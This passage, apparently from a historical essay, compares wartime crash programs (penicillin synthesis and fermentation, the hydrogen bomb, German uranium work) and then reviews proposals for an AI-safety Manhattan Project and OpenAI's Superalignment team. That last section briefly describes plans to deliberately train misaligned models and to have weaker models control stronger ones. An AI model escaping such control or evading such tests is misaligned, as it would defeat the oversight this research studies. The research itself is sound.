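American scientists made some of the same mistakes but had more chances to correct them. In May 1941 the first National Academy of Sciences review still described a bomb that used slow neutrons. The second, in July, included the idea of a fast-neutron bomb, at about the time the British completed their assessment. German officials mostly left the theory of an explosive to Heisenberg, and no independent group checked his work. Such a check would have taken little work, since Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote their memorandum within a few days.

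Pursuing several methods in parallel saves time only if somebody pays to develop more than one of them far enough to be useful. The German project studied several alternatives in laboratories, including six methods of separating isotopes, but none led to a production plant. Its reactor program relied on one source of heavy water.

The most important thing Germany lacked was probably an early commitment. Popp and colleagues estimate that if a large program had started by about mid-1940, a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, though this was very unlikely. A uranium bomb was out of reach in any case. But Germany defeated France in mid-1940, and a new weapon seemed unnecessary. By the time its leaders felt a strong need for one, they had too little time left to build it. Germany's mature science and capable industrial economy did not compress the field without an early decision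 to use them. Germany also lacked adequate checks and backup routes, so we can't conclude from its failure that an early decision would have been enough.

The Americans felt the urgency sooner, partly because they feared a German bomb. Walker doubts that the United States would have invested so much without credible reports of the German project. In Britain, Peierls followed German physics journals during the first few years of the war and concluded there was no crash program. He was right, but nobody could prove it until Allied investigators reached the German laboratories, and by then the American plants were nearly finished.

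## Synthetic penicillin and the hydrogen bomb, two efforts that stayed slow

Two Allied efforts show what happens when people try hard and still make slow progress. The German bomb project can't show this, because the German government never committed itself to building a bomb. OSRD organized the American half of an Anglo-American program to synthesize penicillin chemically, which ended in December 1945 without a practical process. Los Alamos studied the hydrogen bomb from the start but did not test one until 1952.

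### Two routes to penicillin

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. In 1940 Howard Florey's group at Oxford showed that the mold's product, penicillin, protected mice from deadly infections. Florey traveled to the United States in the summer of 1941 to look for manufacturers, because British industry was fully occupied with the war. The mold made very little of the drug, and at the end of 1942 American stocks could treat only about 100 patients, according to *Antibacterial Warfare* (Short, 2021).

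OSRD's Committee on Medical Research, under the pharmacologist Alfred Newton Richards, supported two routes to penicillin at once. Companies could grow the mold on a large scale and extract the penicillin, or chemists could work out the molecule's structure and build it from simpler compounds. Richards and Bush both expected synthesis to be cheaper and more feasible. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) recounts that some people considered large-scale production from mold "chimerical", while some scientists promised a synthesis within months.

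The chemical program was large. Late in 1943 OSRD brought in nine companies, including Merck, Squibb and Pfizer, along with Cornell University, the University of Michigan and the Department of Agriculture. British companies and the Oxford group worked on the same problem under Britain's Medical Research Council. Mailer and Mason, in *Penicillin*, count 39 laboratories in the United States by 1941. That date looks too early, since OSRD chose its contractors only in November 1943. John Sheehan, then a chemist at Merck, later claimed that at least 1,000 chemists took part. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, cites this figure and finds that the three advisers who recommended the contractors apparently had only two days to do so.

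The synthesis program had plenty of staff and resources, but unlike the Radiation Laboratory, it got little of its money from the government. Gross and Sampat describe OSRD's synthesis contracts as "token" agreements without funding. The contracts required monthly progress reports, which OSRD could pass on to the other laboratories, and settled patent rights in advance. The companies paid for their own research, so the total cost is hard to establish. They had a commercial reason to spend because they could patent what they found, although they had to license it to the other participants.

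### A disputed molecule and a missing reaction

To plan the synthesis of a substance, chemists usually need to purify it, identify its elements and then determine how its atoms are joined. Each step depends on the one before, and all three were difficult with penicillin.

Chemists were not even sure which elements penicillin contained. Earlier publications had reported that it had no sulfur. The Oxford chemists got a test result that pointed to sulfur but left sulfur out of their formulas, perhaps, Swann suggests, because they trusted those publications. In September 1943 a trade newspaper reported that chemists doubted whether pure penicillin contained nitrogen. Penicillin contains both sulfur and nitrogen. The molds at Oxford and in America also produced slightly different forms of penicillin, so the two sides were not always analyzing the same compound. In December, Scientific American's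 *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* (1943) reported that synthesis was not yet possible because nobody knew what penicillin was made of.

Late in 1943 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain at Oxford proposed that penicillin contained a beta-lactam, a ring of four atoms. Merck's chemists could not confirm this. The argument lasted until 1945, when Dorothy Hodgkin's work at Oxford settled it in favor of the beta-lactam using X-ray crystallography, which locates atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. The method needs pure crystals, and Squibb announced that it had isolated pure penicillin only in October 1943, so extra crystallographers could not have started much sooner.

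Knowing the structure helped chemists understand why the work was so hard, but not how to make the molecule. The four-membered ring breaks open very easily, so a chemist has to close it under conditions gentle enough to keep it intact. In January 1944, a year before anyone had settled the structure, Merck reported that combining two simpler compounds gave a product with some antibiotic activity. An Oxford group got a similar result two months later. Both groups had made real penicillin, but only in traces, and nobody turned the reaction into a practical process. The US government withdrew its support in December 1945.

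Sheehan moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and returned to the problem in 1948. He had concluded that a rational synthesis was possible but required techniques that chemists did not yet have, so he set out to develop them. For most of the next decade he had no competitors, because other chemists thought the task too difficult or no longer necessary. He and Kenneth Henery-Logan published the first complete synthesis in 1957.

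If 1,000 chemists worked full-time for the two years from the end of 1943, they put in 2,000 person-years. To match that by 1957, Sheehan would have needed more than 200 people for nine years, far more than an ordinary university group. This suggests that a shortage of chemists did not hold up the wartime program. But Sheehan started with the correct structure and a 1,094-page published record of the wartime research, including many failed attempts. His nine years are therefore a rough measure of the time needed to develop the missing methods, not to solve the whole problem.

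Gross and Sampat, drawing on Swann's research, also list other causes of the slow progress. The British and American programs shared information poorly, and chemists struggled to get enough penicillin for their tests. Better management might have helped with both. Mailer and Mason add that drug companies held back information partly for fear of prosecution under the antitrust laws. None of this explains why chemists needed another twelve years to synthesize penicillin once they knew its structure.

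### The rise of fermentation

The other route did not require settling the chemists' arguments about the structure, because the mold already made the molecule. Workers needed only to measure how much penicillin each batch contained. Norman Heatley, a biochemist from Oxford, had devised a test for this, in which samples were placed on a plate of bacteria to see how far the penicillin stopped their growth. Researchers could use the test to compare strains, nutrients and equipment.

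Much of the necessary skill already existed. Florey's American contacts sent him to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialized in fermentation. Its staff had been looking for uses for corn-steep liquor, a by-product of processing corn, and were trying it in almost all their work. When they added it to the mold's nutrients, the penicillin yield rose tenfold. They also looked for strains that would grow throughout a stirred, aerated tank instead of only on the surface of a liquid. The most productive strain came from a moldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market, and researchers elsewhere improved it further with X-rays and ultraviolet light. Pfizer had used a different mold to make citric acid by deep fermentation since 1923, as Swann points out, so its engineers knew how to run such tanks.

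Air bubbling through the fermentation liquid caused severe foaming until Squibb found an additive that prevented it, and purification could destroy two-thirds of the penicillin. A Pfizer executive complained that the mold was "as temperamental as an opera singer", according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. But chemical engineers knew how to investigate these problems, and several companies could work on them at once. On 1 March 1944 Pfizer opened the first large commercial plant to use submerged fermentation, in Brooklyn.

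The monthly figures come from Gross and Sampat, who also report that one patient needed about a million units.

| Month | American output | Patients it could treat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1943 | 425 million units | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion units | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | Nearly 650 billion units | Nearly 650,000 |

Output rose about 276-fold in the first of these years. According to the American Chemical Society, it totaled 1,663 billion units in 1944, up from 21 billion in 1943. (Mailer and Mason give 231 billion for 1943, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for that June.) The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than a dollar in 1945. The plants cost $30 million, and private companies paid nearly three-quarters of it.

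The two routes rewarded effort differently. Improvements in fermentation multiply: if a better nutrient raises the yield tenfold and a better strain doubles it, together they produce twenty times as much. Losses in a chemical synthesis multiply too. In a hypothetical ten-step synthesis where each step converts half of its material, the final yield is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 percent. If chemists cannot perform one of the ten steps at all, they get nothing, however well they do the other nine.

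OSRD had good reason to support both routes, but doing so created a problem that Groves did not have with his uranium plants. Companies were investing their own money in fermentation, and a successful synthesis could have made their tanks worthless. This risk allegedly slowed some of the investment. Bush answered, "Synthesis may make all this obsolete, but it may not."

The comparison separates scientific difficulty from lack of effort unusually well, because the two routes to the same drug shared a sponsor, several companies and a deadline. It also refines the idea of a mature science. Organic chemistry was well developed in 1943, and chemists in OSRD's malaria program made and tested thousands of compounds. Chemists could list the steps toward synthetic penicillin, but they had no method for one step and could not estimate how long finding a method would take.

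The case is imperfect because OSRD's program lasted only about two years and ended after the fermentation plants had met the need. Its thousand chemists might have beaten Sheehan if they had carried on. By 1959 natural penicillin was so cheap that a synthetic copy had little commercial use, but Sheehan could by then make a key intermediate from which chemists could produce new penicillins, and semi-synthetic versions became important drugs.

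### Ten years of work on the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join. Only a fission bomb could produce the conditions to start fusion, so Los Alamos had to develop the fission bomb first. Fermi suggested the hydrogen bomb in 1942, and Edward Teller became its strongest supporter. For most of the next decade, work centered on one concept, the Super.

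The historian Fitzpatrick (1998), in *Igniting The Light Elements*, calls the mathematics of the Super the most difficult problem in postwar physics and stresses how few people worked on it. The main events, several of which she discusses in her concluding chapter, *The Super, The System, and Its Critical Problems*, were these:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1942 | Fermi proposes a fusion weapon, and the Berkeley summer conference discusses it |
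| 1945–46 | Los Alamos runs a simplified calculation on the ENIAC computer, with inconclusive results |
| 1946 | A conference on the Super reaches cautiously optimistic conclusions; Teller leaves Los Alamos |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first fission bomb |
| January 1950 | President Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue |
| 1950 | New calculations persuade most of the experts that the Super is impractical |
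| Early 1951 | Stanislaw Ulam and Teller arrive at a different concept |
| November 1952 | The United States carries out its first full test, code-named Mike |

The hydrogen bomb was tested ten years after Fermi suggested it, longer than the fission bomb took, but Fitzpatrick warns against treating the difference as a delay that needs explaining. The physics was more complicated, fewer people worked on it, nobody had set a deadline, and the military had not ordered such a weapon. She argues that one could just as easily ask why the bomb took so little time, since less than three years passed between Truman's announcement and the test.

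### Machines, ideas and people

The calculations were beyond the computers of the 1940s. Until Los Alamos finished its own computer, the MANIAC, in the early 1950s, no machine could account for all the important effects and treat the problem in more than one dimension. Von Neumann thought people could do the work by hand, but that it would take a hundred or more of them several years. The laboratory did not have the money to hire them, and housing was still short.

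The best evidence that computers were not essential comes from the Soviet program. Soviet physicists tested their first hydrogen device in August 1953, using a concept of their own. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, recalled that teams of human calculators at first did the arithmetic. Fitzpatrick concludes that slow machines were an obstacle to the Super but not to every kind of hydrogen bomb. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet device counts as a true hydrogen bomb, so the comparison is not exact.

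The Super itself was a more serious obstacle. In 1950 Ulam, his wife Françoise, the mathematician Cornelius Everett and others calculated by hand how the weapon might ignite. They found it would need far more of a scarce material than most people at Los Alamos had assumed. A later calculation on ENIAC convinced almost everyone except Teller and Wheeler that there was no practical way to ignite it. Rhodes and Chuck Hansen, another historian of the weapon, argue that Teller's attachment to the Super kept others from looking for other designs, and several of his colleagues thought so too. Fitzpatrick replies that nobody can prove he was the main obstacle.

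The first clear warning about ignition came from a small group working by hand, not from a new machine, which suggests that low effort played a part in the delay. If a similar group had worked full-time on ignition in 1946, it might have found the problem several years sooner. The full calculation would still have needed either many more people or better computers, and an earlier warning would not have supplied the idea that replaced the Super.

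Few people were available to work on the hydrogen bomb because fission weapons had priority. After the war many scientists left Los Alamos, and Norris Bradbury, its new director, allowed work on fusion only if it did not interfere with the fission program. The AEC's scientific advisers agreed. Fermi, one of the advisers, saw the Super partly as an interesting problem that might attract physicists to the laboratory or keep them there. No plant made the special materials in quantity because nobody had an urgent reason to build one. The AEC did not tell the military's liaison bodies about the research, so the armed forces could hardly have demanded faster progress.

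### The dispute over lost time

In 1953 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked leading scientists how much time the country had lost. Teller said four years and five months, from September 1945 to February 1950. Wheeler saw no good reason why the project would not have been four years ahead if it had started in 1946. Von Neumann said that work had resumed in 1950 almost exactly where it had stopped in 1946. Bradbury disagreed, saying that the Super would have been inefficient and unrealistic, and that the computers essential to later weapons became available only in 1951.

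Both sides had reasons to argue as they did. Teller had recently campaigned for a second weapons laboratory by telling officials that the AEC was moving too slowly, and Bradbury was defending his own laboratory's record. Hansen noticed that Teller's answer did not mention that Teller had left in 1946 and had suggested in 1947 postponing work on the Super for two years. Teller and Wheeler also assumed that starting four years earlier would have saved about four years. That would be true only if a larger staff had also abandoned the Super and found the better idea about four years earlier. A crash program in 1946 might have spent heavily on the Super, which was then the favored design.

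The hydrogen bomb is therefore a much weaker test than synthetic penicillin. Before 1950, immature science and low effort would each have slowed progress, and there is no clear way to tell from the record which one did. The years after Truman's announcement are more informative. With a president's backing, Los Alamos first showed that its main concept was impractical, had a better one within about a year, and tested it less than two years later. Urgency may have helped people find the new idea, but they also had eight years of earlier work to build on.

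The Soviet program, which had strong government support, tested its device four years after its first fission bomb, while the United States took more than seven. This suggests that priority mattered, but the Soviet scientists also avoided the Super almost entirely. Sakharov wrote that they gave it little thought because they could not pursue both concepts seriously.

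## What the fast and slow programs had in common and where they differed

We can't tell from the hydrogen bomb's history which causes slowed its progress, but comparing the wartime programs at least rules out some explanations. The table lists the plants that made bomb material separately from the implosion work at Los Alamos, and the two penicillin routes separately from each other, because they faced different problems. The entries on goals and feedback are judgments.

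| Program | Knowledge at the start | Discoveries needed | Clarity of the goal | Routes | Speed of feedback | Scale | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microwave radar | Working long-wave radar; the cavity magnetron | Theory of microwave circuits and faint echoes | Clear for each type of set | Many types of set; three wavelengths | Hours to days | 3,897 staff; about $100 million | First echoes in three months; over 100 systems by 1945 |
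| Uranium and plutonium plants | Fission; the principle of each separation method | Xenon poisoning | Clear product; amount uncertain tenfold | Five at first | Hours at the reactor; months at the uranium plants | Most of the project's $1.89 billion | Material for three bombs by summer 1945 |
| Implosion | Theory of explosions; no workable design | Behavior of plutonium metal; ways to calculate shock waves | Clear: one working device | One method; seven experimental programs | Days to weeks | Part of Los Alamos, which took 4 percent of the cost | Successful test within a year |
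| Penicillin by fermentation | A mold that made the drug; industrial fermentation | Better strains and nutrients | Clear | Several companies and many strains | Quick test of each batch | Plants costing $30 million | Output up 276-fold in a year |
| Radiation protection | X-ray injuries; radium cases; detectors | Plutonium's behavior in the body; cancer risk | Clear for instruments; unclear for a "safe" dose | Animals, radium cases, workers' urine | Minutes for instruments; decades for cancers | Small groups at each site | Rules in about two years; cancer risk after decades |
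| German uranium project | The same published physics | A working reactor design | No decision to build a bomb | Several in laboratories; no production plant | Slow, because materials were scarce | Fewer than 100 staff | No self-sustaining reaction |
| Synthetic penicillin | Organic chemistry, but not the molecule's structure | The structure; a way to close its ring | Clear | Many laboratories; one missing step | Quick test for activity; few clues to the missing step | 1,000 chemists, by one claim | Traces by 1945; full synthesis in 1957 |
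| Hydrogen bomb before 1950 | Basic fusion physics | A workable concept | No order or deadline | Almost only the Super | Months or years for full calculations | Few people | Concept failed in 1950; a different one worked in 1952 |

No single column before the last separates the fast programs from the slow ones. The German physicists started with the same published physics as the Americans. Synthetic penicillin had as clear a goal as any program here. If John Sheehan's figure of 1,000 chemists is right, the program also had nearly as many researchers as the Radiation Laboratory, which employed 1,189 scientists and engineers. Programs that needed discoveries could still be fast, since the implosion teams made several discoveries within a year.

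A combination of three conditions fits the cases better. In radar, the plants, implosion and fermentation, a sponsor was committed, the staff had something to try at every known step, and results came back soon enough to correct mistakes before the deadline. Each slow effort lacked at least one of these conditions. German officials never made the commitment, and the penicillin chemists had no practical way to close the ring. Doctors could write rules for handling plutonium but could not observe the cancers it might cause in time. Before 1950, the hydrogen bomb had neither a firm commitment nor a workable concept.

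The number of routes mattered less than whether they could fail independently. One uranium plant could make up for another's weakness, but every laboratory working on synthetic penicillin needed the same missing reaction, so adding a laboratory only added another attempt at it. Fermentation produced penicillin without that reaction.

### Surface area and runways

Levin and Maas, who doubted that any amount of money could have produced a bomb by 1935, offer a general explanation. They write about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work, but they draw on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. They say a problem has a large "surface area" if researchers can easily divide it and work on the pieces at the same time. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of theoretical breakthroughs from a few leading thinkers, so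 extra staff hardly help. Basic research enlarges the surface area until the field reaches a "runway", the point at which the main theoretical breakthroughs exist and a very large engineering project could finish the rest within several years.

The bound T ≥ max(L, W/n) gives a rough way to put a number on surface area. Extra teams stop helping once W/n falls to L, so the largest useful number of teams is

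W / L.

The hypothetical program with 120 team-months of work and a 30-month chain could use four teams (120/30), while a problem consisting of a single chain can use only one.

Levin and Maas define a "sprint" as a program with roughly 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which shortens a decade or more of work to between three and a half and eight years. At its peak, Apollo took about the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. The LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, by comparison, cost less than $33 million a year over 19 years. Levin and Maas give the Strategic Computing Initiative as an example of a sprint that started too early. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993, pursuing something like general AI with only a primitive understanding of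 what that would require.

They acknowledge that some problems may never have a runway, with progress depending on one last theoretical breakthrough, after which existing technology would be enough to finish quickly. They think this unlikely because large-scale engineering completed all the most comparable projects: the atomic bomb, Apollo, LIGO, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider. But that list contains only successes, and the hydrogen bomb and synthetic penicillin look much more like problems without a runway, because each depended on an idea or method that nobody yet had.

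### Six signs of a runway

Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a field has reached its runway, though they call the signs rough and ask for further research. For each sign, at least one wartime case fits well and at least one fits badly.

| Sign | What to look for | Good fit | Bad fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roadmapped sub-problems | A list of problems whose solutions would add up to the goal | Radar | Implosion, which became essential only in mid-sprint |
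| Production function | Estimates of how results grow with money and other inputs | Fermentation, once plants were running | The bomb plants, which Groves ordered despite a tenfold uncertainty |
| Capital intensiveness | Progress that depends more on equipment than on new discoveries | The bomb plants | Implosion, which depended on skilled people |
| Parallelism | Several approaches to each likely bottleneck | The uranium plants | Synthetic penicillin, with many teams and one bottleneck |
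| Feedback speed | Quick tests of each approach | Radar | Synthetic penicillin, slow despite a quick test |
| Behavior of key actors | Well-informed organizations that suddenly seek or spend far more | Britain and the United States in 1941 | Synthetic penicillin, which experts backed too confidently |

Implosion is the most serious difficulty for Levin and Maas's claim that the roadmap for nuclear weapons had become clear by 1942. The plutonium bomb came to depend on implosion only after Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun, 33 months after Roosevelt's decision. By then, almost three-quarters of the time to the Trinity test had passed. Levin and Maas include a component of the implosion design among their examples of the roadmap's sub-problems, but they are reading a later solution back into the original plan, in which implosion was only a neglected alternative.

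They have a partial answer, because they expect ambitious programs to run into unforeseen problems. They therefore count parallelism as a sign, because a program with several approaches can survive the failure of one. When the gun design failed, the bomb program still had implosion. But this answer weakens the original claim, because the bomb program started with an incomplete list of sub-problems. The list was good enough for most of the work, and when a new problem appeared, the staff could usually break it into measurements and calculations. A field's surface area can therefore grow during a sprint, although the penicillin chemists' experience shows that it may not.

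The production function also needs to be read more loosely. Groves knew that a larger plant would produce more material, but not how much material a bomb would need. He could work with such a rough rule because he could pay for a plant that might turn out too large.

The behavior of key actors is the least reliable sign. OSRD's leaders were too hopeful about synthetic penicillin, and the Allies feared a German sprint that never took place. Levin and Maas accept that governments and firms can be wrong, and suggest only that a sudden change in their behavior should prompt others to ask what they know. In wartime, such a change may be a response to fear.

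### Wartime contracts and later patents

Case histories can't show whether wartime research had lasting effects across many fields. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, held by 461 contractors. After adding patents from the Manhattan Project and other sources, they had 3,137 patented inventions that OSRD had funded. They linked these to American patents in general and followed patenting from 1930 to 1970.

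Their basic unit, a cluster, is one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. In Middlesex communications it was 45.5 percent. They then estimated

ln(patents in year t) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error.

The cluster effect accounts for permanent differences between places and technologies, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected every cluster. βₜ then measures how much more patenting had grown since 1930 in clusters with a larger OSRD share. This version covers only clusters with at least one OSRD patent, because zero has no logarithm.

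Before 1940, patenting trends were similar across clusters, regardless of how much OSRD support they later received. Patenting rose in the more heavily supported clusters during the war, fell back afterward and rose sharply in the 1950s. Gross and Sampat associate a doubling of the OSRD share with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily supported clusters were filing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no support. The figures for a doubling may be slightly high, because the paper's tables report βₜ directly as the gain. For example, βₜ for patents without government funding was 0.221 in the late 1960s, so a doubling multiplies patents by 2^0.221, a gain of about 17 percent rather than 22.

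New firms started patenting in these clusters, and existing firms shifted research into them from elsewhere. OSRD's own contractors and patents that cited OSRD inventions did not account for most of the growth, and postwar government research did not explain the pattern either. But the whole effect came from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, so wartime money built on existing centers of invention rather than creating new ones. The effect was about twice as large where there was a leading university.

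Some of the local growth may have moved from other places, since patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD support. To look for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compared the United States with Britain and France. In the technologies that OSRD had supported most, American patenting rose over 50 percent more than British and French patenting. The comparison controls for anything that affected all British or French technologies equally, but not for other American advantages specific to electronics.

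A version of Oppenheimer's objection also applies to the study, since OSRD may have chosen technologies that were already ripe and might have taken off anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that military need, not long-term commercial promise, determined the choices, and they point to the similar trends before the war. Those trends are good evidence that patenting was not already accelerating. But a technology can be ripe before anyone exploits it, as microwave radar was after Randall and Boot improved the magnetron, and prewar patent counts would not reveal that. Gross and Sampat also cite a 1946 MIT publication claiming that five years of radar work had advanced knowledge by 25 years. That factor of five is close to Rabi's estimate of four, but it too comes from people with a reason to praise the laboratory.

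Even if the estimates are exactly right, patents only show where people invent and in which technologies, not whether a field has sound theory, reliable measurements and trained people. The Radiation Laboratory's 28 textbook volumes did much to establish microwave engineering, but patent counts don't include them. A safety discipline could also mature a great deal without producing many patents. Gross and Sampat hesitate to apply their results to other research programs because the modern research system is larger and more international, and because later attempts to create technology hubs have often disappointed.

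### One customer and one product

Another objection to using the Manhattan Project as a model concerns what happens after the research. *Technology policy and global warming* (Mowery, Nelson and Martin, 2010) argues against copying it or Apollo to fight climate change. Nelson, an economist, had cited the atomic bomb in 1959 as an example of parallel development. In both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, government agencies designed, funded and managed the work to produce one specific solution. The government was effectively the only customer, so it did not need to persuade anyone else to adopt the result.

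Clean energy needs many technologies, and firms and households around the world must choose to buy them. Early versions usually cost more and work less reliably than the equipment they replace, and they improve through decades of use. Mowery and colleagues therefore recommend steady funding from several sources, sharing results widely, and policies that increase demand, such as a price on carbon. They prefer precedents such as American agricultural research, which used local advisers to help farmers adopt new methods, and early computing, where military agencies paid high prices as the first customers.

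The wartime cases support the argument about adoption, but they do not show that a program needs a single product to be fast. The Radiation Laboratory served several kinds of user, and competing companies produced penicillin for large numbers of patients. Having one customer is not enough either, since the hydrogen bomb program was slow even though it had only one possible buyer. Radiation protection shows most clearly why adoption matters. Experts could propose a plutonium limit, but the laboratories had to work under it, and in 1950 an objection from Los Alamos helped to raise it fivefold.

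Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, accept that the Manhattan Project suits only certain problems, but they think a more widely useful model is OSRD, which managed many urgent projects at once and connected researchers with manufacturers and users. They suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic needed something similar. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program, was explicitly modeled on the Manhattan Project and was the most successful part of the response, but the pandemic also raised dozens of other problems. OSRD is therefore a better model for solving the problem of adoption, but its experience with synthetic penicillin shows that it doesn't help when the necessary idea is missing.

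### New fields or mobilized physics

For building devices, "mobilized physics" is the better description, provided it includes chemistry and engineering. Every fast program used methods and experts that existed before it began. James Conant, who helped Bush run the effort, agreed with Oppenheimer on this point, writing that crisis research must draw on "the basic knowledge at hand". The compression was still real, because Bush's organization and Groves's money turned that knowledge into equipment far sooner than ordinary budgets would have.

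The crash programs also relied on mobilization to solve new scientific problems, but Oppenheimer's "exploitation of the known" describes this too narrowly. Wartime researchers made new discoveries, including most of plutonium's phases and practical ways to calculate shock waves. They did so quickly when existing methods could turn a puzzle into a series of tests. None of the cases shows urgency reliably producing a missing idea in the same way. The closest example is the new concept for the hydrogen bomb in 1951, which drew on years of earlier work.

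New fields did grow out of wartime work, but too late to help meet wartime deadlines. The war may well have brought health physics and microwave engineering forward by years, though nobody can say how many.

Eight cases are too few to establish a general law from these answers. If each of the six explanatory columns is rated favorable or unfavorable, there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible rules of the form "a program is fast when all of these are favorable". With so few rows, several rules could fit by chance, and anyone who fills in the columns already knows which programs were fast. Seven of the eight programs were wholly or partly American, several shared leaders and staff, and historians chose which ones to study closely partly because of their fame. Even if the four fast programs were a random sample of all programs with the same advantages, four successes out of four would be compatible with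 a true success rate as low as 47 percent, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

The cases are much stronger as counterexamples, because one is enough to refute a universal claim. Synthetic penicillin shows that a large enough group of scientists with a clear goal can still miss the deadline, and the German project shows that shared knowledge is not enough. Implosion, on the other hand, shows that a crash program can succeed even if its staff don't know all the important sub-problems when they start.

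## Proposals and attempts at a crash program for AI safety

People who cite the Manhattan Project in debates about AI may mean either of two programs. The first would build powerful AI as fast as possible. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, urged Congress to fund such a program to reach artificial general intelligence. The second would speed up AI safety research, much of which concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, including when nobody can check their work. Only the second bears on whether a safety field can be compressed, but the two are hard to separate because some safety proposals would also build more powerful AI.

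### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for safety

Samuel Hammond called for a safety program in Politico in May 2023, when forecasters expected an early form of general AI by 2026. A week later he gave the details in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), on the website of his think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. He wanted the US government to compel the leading AI companies to join a public-private venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and do alignment research together. Outside scientists would be able to study the inner workings of large models.

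Hammond would have left most commercial work alone. Companies developing models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have to accept safety tests and outside audits. They could carry out the largest training runs only in government data centers with no connection to outside networks.

Hammond suggested a budget of "several billion dollars", compared with $24 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project. Much of his budget would pay for models larger than any company could profitably train, so that researchers could study dangerous behavior under controlled conditions years before such models reached the market. He chose the Manhattan Project as his analogy because it set out to master the bomb rather than delay it. But his program would also advance AI capabilities, and he accepted some risk that it would leap straight to superintelligence, meaning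 AI far more capable than any human.

He also wanted to hire many people for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of them, or 0.3 percent, accounted for at least 80 percent of what the neuron did. Such work seems easy to divide among many people, but Hammond noted that the most interesting neurons tend to serve several purposes at once, so a larger staff studying neurons one by one might still not understand the model.

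That same month a sociologist at the University of Chicago proposed a "San Francisco Project" in Salon, an international effort more ambitious than the Manhattan Project. The essay left its organization open. Governments could build a single isolated research facility, fund safety laboratories at several universities, or offer prizes, perhaps including a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment. Unlike Hammond, the sociologist insisted that the project work only on safety, to avoid adding to the dangers. A prize would keep the sponsor from paying for failures, but someone would need to be able to recognize a solution.

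In *A+AI*, a survey of threats from AI and other algorithms, Byrd (2024) recommends that government fund "a crash project of research". Its possible goals include alignment, more reliable language models, better watermarks and better detection of faked video. Byrd gives no budget but suggests that an international center like CERN, the European physics laboratory, might house the project. He also writes that nobody can yet define alignment. Engineers can test a deepfake detector on known fakes, so the project could make good progress on some goals while learning little about alignment.

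The forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a crash program that would first need a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of leading AI scientists who agree on the danger and already have a broad roadmap. The post considers what research would prepare for such a project, without advocating one. It suggests clarifying the case that AI is dangerous and narrowing down the possible approaches to alignment. In the terms used for the wartime programs, this research would help the science mature before anyone mobilizes it.

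### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, came closer to an actual crash program than any of these proposals did. On 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

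According to the announcement, existing methods would not be enough because developers trained models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people cannot reliably rate the work of a system much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human, and run it on vast amounts of compute to do the rest of the research. To make this researcher trustworthy, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and would search automatically for bad behavior. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

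OpenAI's plan combined mobilization with a search for new ideas. The company said that the problem needed "scientific and technical breakthroughs", but it also wanted to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. If the automated researcher worked, compute could make up for a shortage of scientists, which OSRD could not do with money in 1944. But the plan began with a serial step, because the team had to align the first such system before anyone could safely hand the research over to it.

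OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. The team had a deadline, but its success would depend on expert opinion rather than a single decisive test.

The team's best-known result was a December 2023 paper. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, describes it as a successful attempt to have a less powerful AI model control a more powerful one. Humans supervising a superintelligence would be in the position of the weaker model, so the experiment let researchers study a future problem with existing models. It could not show that the method would work with a much larger gap in capability.

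In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members, a little over ten months into the planned four years.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised compute. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. One of them said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

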